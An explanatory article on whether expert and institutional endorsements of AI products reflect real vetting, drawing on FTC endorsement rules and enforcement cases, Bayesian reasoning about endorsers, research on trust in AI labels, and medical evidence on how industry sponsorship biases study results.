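# When trusted experts endorse AI systems, does the endorsement track real vetting?

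## What counts as endorsing an AI system, and what counts as vetting it?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) often ask outsiders such as hospitals, physicians, academic scientists and AI safety testers to vouch for it. An endorsement is a public act by which such an expert or institution lends credibility to an AI product or to a claim about it. Vetting is an examination of the product itself that could have ended in a negative verdict. An expert or institution can endorse a product without vetting it, though people tend to assume that an endorsement implies vetting.

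The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, gives the example of a well-known DJ in its *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023). The DJ talks on the radio about enjoying a certain coffee maker in the morning, but has used it only at the manufacturer's demonstration, where there was little chance of finding anything wrong with it. By contrast, independent testing of a tool from the company Workado, meant to detect machine-written text, could have confirmed or contradicted the company's accuracy claim. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, according to the law firm Hudson Cook. The testing found 53% on general-purpose writing, close to what guessing would give, according to *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

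### The forms an endorsement takes

The simplest endorsement is a testimonial, a sentence of praise with a name under it. The expert has usually tried the product or watched someone else use it, but readers tend to infer that the expert uses it regularly and has a considered opinion of it. Sometimes the praise doesn't come from an expert at all. DoNotPay sold a subscription chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer", and its website displayed a quotation, credited to the Los Angeles Times, that likened the service to a human lawyer. The FTC traced the quotation to a high-school student's opinion piece on a part of the newspaper's site where young people post their own work.

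The role of an advisory council is vaguer. Members typically comment on plans and prototypes, and the company decides what to do with the comments. Outsiders tend to read the list of names as approval of whatever the company later releases. For instance, OpenAI took advice from physicians on ChatGPT Health, but an outside doctor, Eric Topol, called its erratic answers "totally unacceptable" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

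In co-development, experts supply the cases, labels or rules that engineers use to build the system, as oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering did for IBM's Watson for Oncology. Building a system is a different job from vetting it, and people who have spent years building one are not well placed to vet it. Yet the public tends to infer from a hospital's involvement that the hospital has tested the finished product and trusts it with its own patients.

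A co-authored study looks more like vetting. Radiologists who publish accuracy figures for an imaging tool with the vendor's engineers have typically contributed scans and helped with the design. Readers infer that someone outside the company checked the figures, but that may not be true.

Experts who build a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing AI models, may never use any particular product. For example, mathematicians wrote problems for FrontierMath, a benchmark that OpenAI paid for. When a developer announces a high score, the model gains some credibility from the mathematicians' reputation, though they vouched only for the questions.

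Pre-release testing comes closest to what most people imagine vetting to be. An outside evaluator, such as METR or Apollo Research, gets access to a model before the public does and looks for dangerous abilities or behaviour. The developer then describes the work in a system card, the report it publishes with the model. Often the testing has no pass mark and the evaluator only describes what the model did, though readers may naturally assume that the model passed.

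The last kind of endorsement is the seal or certificate. A certifying body compares the product, or sometimes only the paperwork about it, with a standard and licenses a mark, which buyers take to mean laboratory testing. Under the FTC's Guides, an organisation's name or seal can be an endorsement by itself, without any words of praise.

Radiology gives some idea of how heavily companies that sell AI to hospitals rely on other people's credibility. In August 2021, 133 companies offered 393 AI applications for diagnostic radiology, according to company websites, regulatory documents and publications. Of these companies, 75% promoted partnerships with medical or academic institutions, slightly more than the 72% that pointed to legal approvals. Smaller shares advertised their teams' expertise (56%), showed examples of their products in use (53%), and cited scientific evidence or their own part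 in research (52%).

That 52% overstates the clinical evidence because it includes taking part in research as well as having results, and the results were often accuracy figures on the companies' own training and test data. Systematic evidence that a product saved time, cut costs or improved care in a working radiology department was scarce. Vendors disclosed where the training data came from for only 8% of the applications. While 72% of companies cited approvals, only half of the applications had one. The first figure counts companies and the second counts applications, but approval of one product could make a company's other products seem more credible. These figures describe the market in 2021, before chatbots reached the clinic, and the proportions may well have changed since.

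### Four conditions for vetting

An examination counts as vetting when the examiner worked with the version of the product on offer, ran a test the product could have failed, was competent to judge the result, and was free to report it.

Keeping in contact with an endorser takes real work when the product is software. In one of the FTC's examples, a building contractor praises an exterior paint, and the manufacturer then changes the formula so that one coat is enough. Before running the advertisement again, the manufacturer has to ask the contractor whether they would still use the paint and still hold the same view. AI developers change their products far more often than paint makers do, and an update can alter a model's behaviour in ways that nobody intended. A physician's examination of the spring version applies to the autumn version only to the extent that the two behave alike, and somebody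 has to check whether they do.

Whether a product could have failed a test depends on what the examiner measured it against. HeHealth sold an AI app for detecting sexually transmitted infections from images. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, which reported on the FTC's letter closing its inquiry, the data behind the app included images from people whose infections no diagnostic test had confirmed. If nobody knows whether the person in an image was infected, nobody can show that the app judged that image wrongly. HeHealth agreed to withdraw the app. In Workado's case, the FTC alleged that the company had trained its model to classify only academic writing, so a trial on student essays might have gone well. The model failed when someone tested the company's claim that it was accurate on text in general.

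An expert's competence has to match the question they are vouching for. The FTC's example is an "engineer" who endorses a car and turns out to be a chemical engineer. With medical AI the mismatch can be harder to spot. An oncologist can tell whether a treatment recommendation is sensible but may not notice that some test patients were also in the training data, while a computer scientist may catch the overlap but miss a dangerous dose. For many products no single person is competent to judge the whole system, so vetting needs both kinds of expertise, and a famous expert in one field doesn't make up for the lack of the other.

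Freedom to report is the easiest condition to overlook, because readers can't tell when a result has been left out. Evolv, an American company that sells AI weapons scanners to stadiums and schools, allowed the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), a university centre, to test them. BBC News reported in *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* that NCS4's public report gave the scanner 2.84 out of 3. A private report on the same tests gave its detection of large knives 1.3 out of 3. The scanner missed large knives in 42% of 24 walkthroughs, or about ten times. With so small a sample, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to three fifths, but even a quarter is too high for a product whose chief executive had said that it had signatures for "all the large tactical knives".

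NCS4 had expert staff and tested the real machine, which partly failed, but its public report omitted that result. Emails showed an Evolv employee using "tracked changes" to delete the 1.3 score and the conclusion that the scanner did not detect knives consistently. NCS4 replied that it had not let Evolv edit the report directly and had used the feature to collect feedback. Evolv did not dispute the private findings but argued that publishing them would give attackers a blueprint. That argument has some merit, and BBC News itself withheld the types of knife that got through. It applies less well to an overall score, however, and NCS4 had recommended "full transparency to potential customers" in its private report.

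An expert's endorsement can be poor evidence that a product works even when the expert is competent, sincere and careful. In another FTC example, a dermatologist who is a paid adviser to a drug company asks for the evidence behind an acne treatment before calling it "clinically proven". The company supplies a study with no apparent flaws but withholds a larger and better controlled one that found no significant improvement. Under the Guides, the company would be liable but the dermatologist would not. Because the company chose which evidence to share, the dermatologist could have seen the same study and written the same post even if the treatment were useless.

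### Independence and conflicts of interest

An examiner is independent if their pay, access and right to publish do not depend on the developer liking the result. A conflict of interest is a tie, financial or other, that could bias an expert's judgement, whether or not it does, so pointing one out is not an accusation. For example, the American Medical Association's website carried a profile of an AI start-up called RecoverX. The profile, *Startup’s evidence-based AI aims to enrich physician decision-making*, discloses that Health2047, the association's own venture firm, "helped shape, and invested in" the company. Readers can discount the profile accordingly, but they can't tell by how much.

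Vetting can be real without being independent. An employee of the developer can run a severe test, and many do, but they need the company's permission to disclose a bad result. The research firm IPVM, which obtained the documents, says in *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* that Evolv paid for the testing without either side disclosing it, devised the criteria, and took the report through at least 14 drafts. IPVM has some history with Evolv, which had earlier refused to let it test the scanner. But its account rests on the centre's own files, and it would explain how a respectable examiner came to publish such a flattering number.

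Payment alone does not show whether an endorsement reflects real vetting. In one example from the FTC's Guides, a paper manufacturer pays an outside association a reasonable fee to evaluate its product, then prints the association's seal on the packaging. The company need not disclose the fee, because consumers expect certification to cost money. A website that ranks headphones by how much manufacturers pay is different, because the payment determines the ranking and disclosing it would not cure the deception. Most real arrangements fall between these two cases. The evaluator receives the same fee whatever it finds, but its next contract may depend on the finding. The Guides also list early access to a product among the benefits that can affect an endorser's credibility. This matters for AI because an outside evaluator can test an unreleased model only if the developer grants access.

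### The FTC's standard for expert endorsements

Section 255.3 of the Guides comes close to making vetting a condition of lawful expert endorsement. The expert must have evaluated the product through "an actual exercise of the expertise" and examined or tested it at least as thoroughly as an equally qualified expert would normally need to in order to support the same conclusion. If the advertisement implies that the product is better than its rivals, the expert must have compared them and found that it is.

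In one example, a doctor who has read only letters from satisfied customers or a study in rodents says that a drug will safely lower cholesterol by 50 points. Both the doctor and the advertiser are liable. In another, a manufacturer advertises that a large hospital chose its drug over competing products, when the hospital chose it because each dose came in a separate package. The hospital was competent and did choose the drug, but its reason was unrelated to what consumers would infer from the choice. Much the same is true when a hospital buys a diagnostic AI because it integrates easily with the existing records software, and the vendor then advertises the purchase.

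Under section 255.4, an organisation's endorsement must also fairly reflect the collective judgement of the group. An expert organisation must use recognised experts, or standards that it had already adopted and that suit the product. If a chiropractic association endorses a mattress by applying a standard, that standard must measure mattresses in general, not the special features of the advertised one. Criteria that a company devises to test its own scanner would be hard to defend under this rule. A reputable name is also not enough to justify a seal. In the FTC's example of car parts "approved" by an "American Institute of Science", even a truly independent institute must have run valid tests, and the results must support the message.

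These provisions, still in the federal code in June 2026, are the FTC's interpretation of section 5 of the FTC Act, the general ban on deceptive practices, and they cover only advertising. A film critic's review becomes an endorsement when the producer quotes it in an advertisement. By the same logic, a professor's paper or a benchmark score falls outside the Guides until a developer uses it in marketing. The standard for experts also depends on how much their profession agrees about adequate testing. Physicians broadly agree on what kind of trial would support a claim about cholesterol, but far less on how much testing a physician should do before calling a general-purpose chatbot safe for patients, so a fairly casual look might pass as normal.

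In AI cases, the FTC has come close to the standard without squarely applying it to an expert. Its 2024 case against Evolv had two counts. In a concurring statement, Commissioner Andrew Ferguson said the second concerned the company's use of the NCS4 report as validation by "a trusted, fully independent third party". Evolv settled, so no court decided whether the claim was deceptive. The FTC announced that the order forbids the company from misrepresenting "testing, or the results of any testing". In January 2025 the FTC announced a $1 million settlement with accessiBe, which sold an AI tool for making websites accessible to people with disabilities. The agency alleged that accessiBe had presented articles on other sites as impartial reviews while hiding its ties to the reviewers. The complaint against DoNotPay, which had to pay $193,000, directly raised the lack of examination. The FTC said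 the company had never hired or retained attorneys to test the quality of its legal features.

In all three cases the FTC acted against the company that made the claim, not against anyone who had endorsed it. It is uncertain how hard the agency will pursue such cases in future. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported that in December 2025 the FTC revisited an earlier order against Rytr, whose AI tool generated product reviews, and cited the White House's AI Action Plan. But DLA Piper (2026) also counted three new FTC cases over deceptive AI marketing between April 2025 and February 2026.

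## How much should an expert's endorsement change anyone's mind?

People who see an endorsement usually can't find out whether the expert examined the product properly, but they still have to decide how much weight to give it. They can use probability theory to work this out if they are willing to guess three numbers: how likely it was, before they saw the endorsement, that the product was good, how often the endorser approves good products, and how often the endorser approves bad ones.

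The method is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. It is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A 30% chance corresponds to odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the endorsement = odds before the endorsement × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the endorsement is if the product is good than if it is bad. Suppose that 30% of the AI products in some market are good, and that an examiner endorses 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The ratio is 90 divided by 20, or 4.5. An endorsement multiplies the odds that a product is good by 4.5, from 0.43 to 1.93, which raises the probability from 30% to about 66%. Counting products gives the same answer. Out of 100 products, the examiner endorses 27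 of the 30 good ones and 14 of the 70 bad ones, so 27 of the 41 endorsed products are good.

Now suppose another examiner endorses 90% of good products and 90% of bad ones. The ratio is 1, so a buyer who thought a product had a 30% chance of being good should still think so after the endorsement. This examiner may be more famous than the first and just as sincere, but would probably have endorsed the product even if it were bad.

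The ratio is especially sensitive to how the examiner treats bad products. If the first examiner endorsed every good product but still endorsed 20% of the bad ones, the ratio would rise only to 5 and the buyer's belief to 68%. A stricter examiner who endorsed just 60% of the good products and 5% of the bad ones would have a ratio of 12, and their endorsement would raise the buyer's belief to 84%. The stricter examiner would reject 40% of the good products, but their endorsements would be stronger evidence.

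### When the developer picks the endorser

The calculation so far assumes that the buyer would have heard the examiner's verdict either way. In practice, the developer often decides whom to ask and which answers to publicise. Suppose a developer quietly asks ten examiners, each as discerning as the first and working separately. If any of them says yes, the developer announces that an expert has endorsed the product.

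A good product is almost certain to get at least one yes. A bad product misses out only if all ten examiners reject it, and the chance of that is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 11%. So a bad product gets an endorsement to announce about 89% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.12, and the announcement raises the buyer's belief from 30% to only about 32%. Much of the loss comes from the first few extra examiners:

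| Examiners asked | Chance that a good product gets a yes | Chance that a bad product gets a yes | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 66% |
| 2 | 99% | 36% | 2.75 | 54% |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 67% | 1.49 | 39% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 89% | 1.12 | 32% |

All ten examiners may have done careful, honest work, but the buyer hears only from the one who said yes. If the developer had to publish all ten answers, one yes and nine refusals would count heavily against the product, because a good product would get about nine approvals and a bad one about two.

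Selection can happen without anyone planning it, because experts who think poorly of a product are likely to turn down a seat on its advisory council, and companies tend to approach people who already like the technology. A developer can avoid this by naming one examiner before the work starts and committing to publish the verdict whatever it is. The endorsement then keeps its full ratio of 4.5.

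### When the endorsers share their evidence

A long list of endorsers looks more convincing than a single name, sometimes rightly so. If several examiners test a product separately and the developer discloses every verdict, each approval multiplies the odds by 4.5. Two approvals raise the belief from 30% to 90%, three raise it to more than 97%, and ten would leave practically no doubt.

But suppose that none of the ten has tested the product. They have all read the same company data, which look convincing for 90% of good products and 20% of bad ones, and any competent reader endorses a product whose data look convincing. The ten will then always agree, so their joint endorsement has the same ratio as a single endorsement, 4.5, and the belief stops at 66%. In the FTC's acne example, the company showed a dermatologist a favourable study and withheld a better one. Nine more dermatologists shown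 only the favourable study would have been misled in the same way.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), worked out the general condition under which a second expert's agreement adds anything. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, yet learning that one of them agrees should not move anybody, because the follower would have agreed even if the guru were wrong. The followers don't have to be slavish for this to hold. Someone who agrees with the guru only 40% of the time still adds nothing if they agree just as often when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". The second opinion adds weight only if:

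P(second expert agrees, given that the first believes the claim and it is true) > P(second expert agrees, given that the first believes the claim and it is false)

An expert can meet this condition by running a separate experiment, or by checking the first expert's reasoning for objections that the first expert missed, as long as they would have dissented if an objection had held up. So experts who read the same company's data can add something to each other's verdicts. Suppose that when a bad product's data look convincing, each reader has a one-in-ten chance of spotting what is wrong, and that readers never raise false alarms about good products. If ten such readers all approve, the ratio is about 13 and the belief rises to 85%. Ten separate tests would justify a much stronger belief. If the developer can replace readers who object until it has ten approvals, the ratio drops back to 4.5.

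John Pollock, another philosopher, suggested to Goldman that laypeople could count experts after all. He argued that people may treat a factor they know nothing about as irrelevant until they have evidence that it matters. A layperson who has no idea whether two experts influenced each other could therefore presume that they didn't, and add up their opinions. Goldman answered that this presumption is unrealistic because people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person or group, even if they haven't influenced each other, and laypeople can know this.

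For AI products, Goldman seems right whenever the developer supplied the data or ran the demonstration, because we then know that the experts relied on a common source. Pollock's presumption is more plausible for evaluators who gathered their own data in different places. Goldman concedes that a layperson may be justified in siding with experts who are nearly unanimous. When the split is more even, the smaller group might be more reliable and its members less dependent on each other, so a simple majority is weak evidence of which side is right.

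### Other evidence a layperson can use

Goldman's larger question was how people who can't judge a subject for themselves can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. John Hardwig, also a philosopher, had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert must be blind. Goldman replied that people who lack the expert's reasons can still have reasons to think the expert's are good. Agreement among other experts is one of the five kinds of evidence he discusses. The others are the two experts' arguments, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

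Laypeople often can't check the technical claims in an argument, but they can watch a debate and notice that one expert keeps answering objections while the other never does. Goldman considers this a fallible sign of greater expertise, and he warns that a well-coached witness can seem better informed than they are. Endorsements of AI products usually come without an opponent, so buyers don't see how the endorser would handle an objection.

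Credentials are another form of agreement. When a university awards a degree, established experts certify that the holder knows the field's methods and basic facts. The degree is useful evidence of competence, but it doesn't show how closely the holder examined a particular product. A cardiologist has the same qualifications whether she tested a heart-monitoring app for ten minutes or a month.

According to Goldman, an expert's interests are among the easier things for outsiders to discover, and they can distort an opinion even if the expert isn't lying. He cites research on cancer drugs in which company-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions much less often than reports with nonprofit funding. In the running example, if a conflict of interest led the first examiner to approve 40% of bad products instead of 20%, the ratio would halve to 2.25, and the belief after an endorsement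 would be 49% instead of 66%. Goldman worries more about biases shared across a whole field, such as a habit of exaggerating results to attract funding, because asking more people in the field won't correct them.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. He argues that laypeople can assess them, even though they presumably couldn't judge an expert's past claims when they were made, because some claims become easy to check later. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Laypeople can check endorsements the same way if a product's failures eventually become visible.

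An expert's track record still has to be compared with the share of all products that are good. In the running example, 66% of the products that the discerning examiner endorses turn out to be good, against 30% for the examiner who approves nearly everything, and a few dozen endorsements would usually be enough to tell them apart. In a market where 90% of products are good, the figures would be 98% and 90%. The undiscerning examiner would then look fairly reliable, and telling the two apart would take far more endorsements of AI products than most experts will ever make.

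### Could reputation keep endorsers honest?

An expert's reputation is valuable because people trust it, and one bad endorsement could damage it. This gives experts a reason to examine a product before praising it, even if nobody forces them to. Suppose an expert's reputation is worth $1 million in future work and a developer offers $50,000 to endorse a bad product. If exposure would destroy that reputation, an expert who accepts loses money on average whenever the chance of exposure is above 5%. The same risk discourages carelessness, especially for a famous hospital, which has far more to lose.

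The argument depends on whose good opinion the expert needs. Goldman gives the example of a witness whom defence lawyers regularly hire in civil suits. Her future income depends on her reputation as a defence witness, so she has a reason to testify strongly for whichever defendant hires her. An expert who earns fees from developers may be in a similar position. Buyers would like the expert to have a reputation for strictness, but a developer looking for its next adviser might not.

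Slow feedback weakens the deterrent. If a screening tool misses slightly more cancers than its developer claimed, it may take years of follow-up to notice. By then the developer may have replaced the version the expert saw, and it will be hard to show that the endorsement was wrong.

Blame can also be shared. When an AI tool fails in a hospital, the vendor, the regulator, the hospital's purchasing committee, the advisers and the staff using it may each have contributed. If five parties share the damage equally, the expert in the example stands to lose $200,000 instead of $1 million, so accepting the $50,000 pays unless the chance of exposure is above 25%.

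Buyers can punish bad endorsements only if they remember them. If nobody records which products an expert has endorsed and how each turned out, a new customer sees the expert's impressive title but not their track record. Refusals to endorse are even harder to see, so strict experts get little credit for the products they turn down. Reputation is probably most effective as a check on someone like a reviewer of coding tools who publishes every month, under their own name, for readers who try the tools the same day.

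### How endorsements affect trust in AI

Weak endorsements matter because they can influence people. The experiments so far suggest that a respected name raises trust in AI, though people also respond to what they learn about quality.

The largest study is a survey experiment by Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash that a medical AI would diagnose from a photograph. Each person saw six pairs of hypothetical visits and chose the visit they preferred from each pair. The researchers randomly varied how well the AI performed, whether a clinician was present, what data the AI had learned from, and who had approved or certified it.

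Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a famous American hospital group, made people 11 percentage points more likely to choose a visit, the same increase as approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Certification by the local hospital added 8 points. The researchers assigned the AI's performance separately, so the Mayo Clinic's name didn't indicate how good the AI was, but it still attracted people. People also cared about quality, and an AI that performed better than a specialist gained 32 points over one that performed worse than a general practitioner.

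The 11 points are an average over good and bad systems, so they don't show whether certification helped the worst AI as much as the best. The respondents weren't necessarily irrational, since they could reasonably have supposed that the Mayo Clinic had checked something else, such as safety. But they were told plainly how well the AI performed, which real patients rarely are. Without that information, a famous name might well influence people more.

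People seem to care less about the kind of testing behind a claim than about whether experts endorse it. Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, showed 340 American patients pairs of labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. A statement that medical experts endorsed the app raised the chance that people would trust it by 7.3 percentage points. A statement that researchers had validated it on patients from outside the development sites, instead of only internally, raised it by 2.8 points.

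In a second experiment with the same patients, the endorsement made the label's information more credible, while external validation made no detectable difference. External validation is better evidence that an app will work for new patients, but many people may not know what the term means. More than three quarters of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, so the general public might understand it even less.

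Endorsing one feature of an app can also make people less likely to question its other features. In *Users' Perceptions and Trust in AI in Direct-to-Consumer mHealth*, an interview study of people who use health apps, one participant said that if they used an app on a therapist's advice and saw great improvements, they probably wouldn't question what data it collected. A therapist may have good reason to think an app helps patients without having looked at its data practices.

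Some evidence suggests that a trusted name doesn't make people trust a bad product more. In an experiment reported in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), 100 people rated answers to medical questions under randomly assigned labels. They trusted accurate AI answers more when the label credited a doctor, but the researchers found no such effect for inaccurate answers. The experiment tested false authorship, not endorsement, and a study this small could easily miss a modest effect. Participants could also read and judge the answers for themselves, which people can't do with a scanner or a risk score.

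Results for certification labels are mixed. *Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) found in three experiments that a simple label increased people's trust in an AI system and their intention to use it. Seeing a labelled system also made people trust unlabelled ones less. A developer with a good product could therefore lose customers without a label, so it has a reason to get one even if the certifier's test is weak.

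*In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust, although trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. That response is sensible if they knew how often the institution rejects products, but their confidence could equally have come from recognizing its name. Participants understood the seals for verification least, yet verification was what they most wanted for the AI system.

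## What has medicine learned about sponsors' money and experts' conclusions?

To judge an endorsement, people need some idea of how often the endorser approves bad products, and hardly anyone has counted this for AI products. Medical researchers have counted something similar for drugs and medical devices since the mid-1990s. They compare studies sponsored by a product's manufacturer with studies that others paid for, and experts who take manufacturers' money with experts who don't.

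### How often sponsored studies favour the sponsor

The best-known summary comes from Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) gathered 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies with other studies. For a typical paper, researchers collect the trials in one area of medicine, sort them by declared funding, and count how many in each group favour the product. The 75 papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

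Sponsored studies had favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies. If half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of sponsored ones would. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, was 1.17 to 1.37, so the sponsored figure in this example could be between 59% and 69%.

The gap was slightly wider for conclusions, where researchers say what their results mean. Sponsored studies had favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as other studies (1.19 to 1.51), or about 67% of the time against 50%. Their conclusions matched their own results 0.83 times as often (0.70 to 0.98). If results and conclusions agree in 90% of other studies, they agree in about 75% of sponsored ones.

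Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. For results about a product's harms, four papers gave a ratio of 1.37, with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93. That interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so sponsorship may not have affected these results.

Most of the evidence is about drugs, while much medical AI is legally classed as a device. The reviewers found no sign that the link between sponsorship and conclusions differed for devices, but only four papers allowed the comparison.

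### How a sponsor can get a favourable study without faking data

A company can test its product against a weak alternative. Helle Krogh Johansen and Peter Gøtzsche documented an example in 1999, in trials of Pfizer's antifungal drug fluconazole for cancer patients with weakened immune systems. Most of the patients who received the older drug, amphotericin B, took it by mouth, although the gut absorbs very little of it. The trials were weak vetting because fluconazole was unlikely to do worse than a drug given this way. Such a trial can be properly randomised and still not show which drug works better when doctors use both correctly.

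The company also decides what to measure. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) describes a trial that Merck ran after its painkiller Vioxx had gone on sale. The stated purpose was to show that Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems than naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck's chief scientist counted the trial among "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant". Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, which a comparison of stomach problems could not have shown.

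Researchers can even change the main outcome once they have the data, and readers will rarely find out. They can find out when a company submits a drug to the FDA for approval, because it must register its trials with the agency, fix the methods in advance and hand over the results, good or bad. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and looked for the matching journal articles.

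In 11 of the trials, the drug had not clearly beaten the placebo on the main outcome the company had chosen in advance, but the journal article presented a positive result as if it were the main one. Nine of these articles left out the original main outcome. The other two gave it less prominence than a result that looked better.

An even larger number of disappointing trials never appeared in a journal:

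| The FDA's judgement | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |

A psychiatrist who read every article would have seen positive results for 48 of 51 trials, or 94%. In the FDA's data, 51% of trials were positive. The drugs did work better than placebo on average, but the published articles overstated the effect by about a third. A positive article was still some evidence that the FDA had judged the trial positive, because one appeared for 97% of the positive trials and 31% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 3.

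Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether sponsors and authors had not submitted the disappointing trials or journals had rejected them. Their study also doesn't compare companies with other sponsors. It does show how misleading the published record can be, even when the underlying trials are good enough for a regulator.

The record has since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. They found that journals had accurately reported 47% of the trials that weren't positive, up from 11% for the older drugs. In the main analysis, the published articles exaggerated the drugs' effect by half as much as before. Medical journals had begun to require advance registration of trials in 2005, and a 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials. Turner and colleagues think these rules probably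 helped, though lawsuits and bad publicity might have had a similar effect without them.

An article can report a negative result in full and still use favourable wording to make the treatment look effective. Two of the newer trials, both of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine, found no significant benefit in the planned analysis. The company published them in one article, which pooled the patients and used a different statistical method to handle dropouts, and the combined result was significant. The abstract gave the pooled result, while the two separate results did not appear until the fifth page of the results section. In a larger set of 105 antidepressant trials, *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* identified five more articles that reported a negative result but declared the treatment effective in the abstract.

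Systematic reviews, in which researchers gather and assess all the studies on a question, show the effect of wording most clearly because the evidence is fixed. Hansen, Lundh and colleagues, in *The Influence of Industry Funding and Other Financial Conflicts of Interest*, combined nine studies covering 998 such reviews. Reviews with industry funding or authors with financial conflicts of interest had similar results to the rest, but they reached favourable conclusions almost twice as often (1.96; 1.23 to 3.13).

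### Why standard quality checks miss these problems

Researchers usually grade a trial using a risk-of-bias checklist. They ask whether chance alone decided which patients got the drug, whether the staff enrolling patients could predict the next assignment, whether anyone knew which treatment each patient was getting, how many patients dropped out, and whether the article reports the trial's planned outcomes.

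Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of these questions. They did better on blinding, which keeps patients and researchers from knowing who receives which treatment (1.25; 1.05 to 1.50). A careful reader who relied on the checklist would therefore trust sponsored studies at least as much as the rest.

The checklist is meant to show whether a trial compared its two groups fairly. It doesn't cover whether the older treatment was a suitable comparison or how the trial's report is worded, and nobody can apply it to an unpublished trial. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to the current standard for reporting randomised trials, treats the relevance of the comparison treatment as part of a trial's overall rigour, separately from its risk of bias.

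The checklist includes switched outcomes, but the person checking can't spot one without knowing the original plan. For ten of the 105 antidepressant trials, nobody could have worked out from the published literature, without the FDA's files, that the planned analysis had failed.

### Do sponsors simply back better products?

At least part of the gap has an innocent explanation. Trials are expensive, so a company has good reason to test the drugs it expects to succeed. It can also afford large trials, which are more likely to detect a real benefit.

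How far a reader should trust a favourable sponsored trial depends heavily on which explanation is right. Suppose that half of all drugs are good, and that independent trials come out favourably for 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Then 80% of the favourable independent trials will concern good drugs. Now suppose that 64% of sponsored trials are favourable, compared with 50% of independent ones. If sponsors test the same mix of drugs but bias the trials, so that 88% of good drugs and 40% of bad ones succeed, only 69% of their favourable trials will concern good drugs. If the trials are as fair as the independent ones but sponsors choose better drugs to test, so that 73% are good, the share will be about 92%, and a favourable sponsored trial will be better evidence than a favourable independent one.

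Oostrom, an economist, separated the two explanations by finding trials that compared the same drugs but had different sponsors. Wyeth, for example, introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and paid for trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Three trials are too few to prove much, so Oostrom made the same kind of comparison across all available double-blind trials of 21 antidepressants and 14 antipsychotics.

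A drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved in the trial than when it faced the same competitors without its manufacturer's involvement. It was also 73% more likely to rank as the best drug in the trial. The drugs were the same, so sponsors can't have achieved this by picking better ones. The trials were also similar in size, length, dose and patients, and adjusting for these features barely changed the estimate. Most of the gap disappeared when Oostrom added unpublished trials, so the main problem for these drugs was that companies' disappointing trials were less likely to be published.

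The innocent explanation is still partly right, because Oostrom also found that companies do test more effective drugs. But they also choose weaker drugs to compare them with. Cochrane's figure of 1.27 therefore reflects both good judgement and bias, and nobody knows the proportions for medicine as a whole. The 49% figure covers only psychiatric drugs, and it leaves out any advantage from choosing a weak comparison drug, since the comparison drugs were also the same.

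Some researchers have found no sponsorship effect. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, a study of cardiovascular trials, found that effects were almost the same size with and without industry involvement. But industry had funded 88% of the trials, which left few for comparison. In 178 hand surgery trials, *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* found no relationship between conflicts of interest and results that favoured the funder.

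*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* compared animal studies of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. The industry-sponsored studies found smaller benefits than the others, but 18 of 19 drew a favourable conclusion, compared with 21 of 28 of the others. Favourable conclusions were therefore 1.26 times as common in the sponsored studies, but the confidence interval (0.99 to 1.60) narrowly includes 1, so chance could explain the difference.

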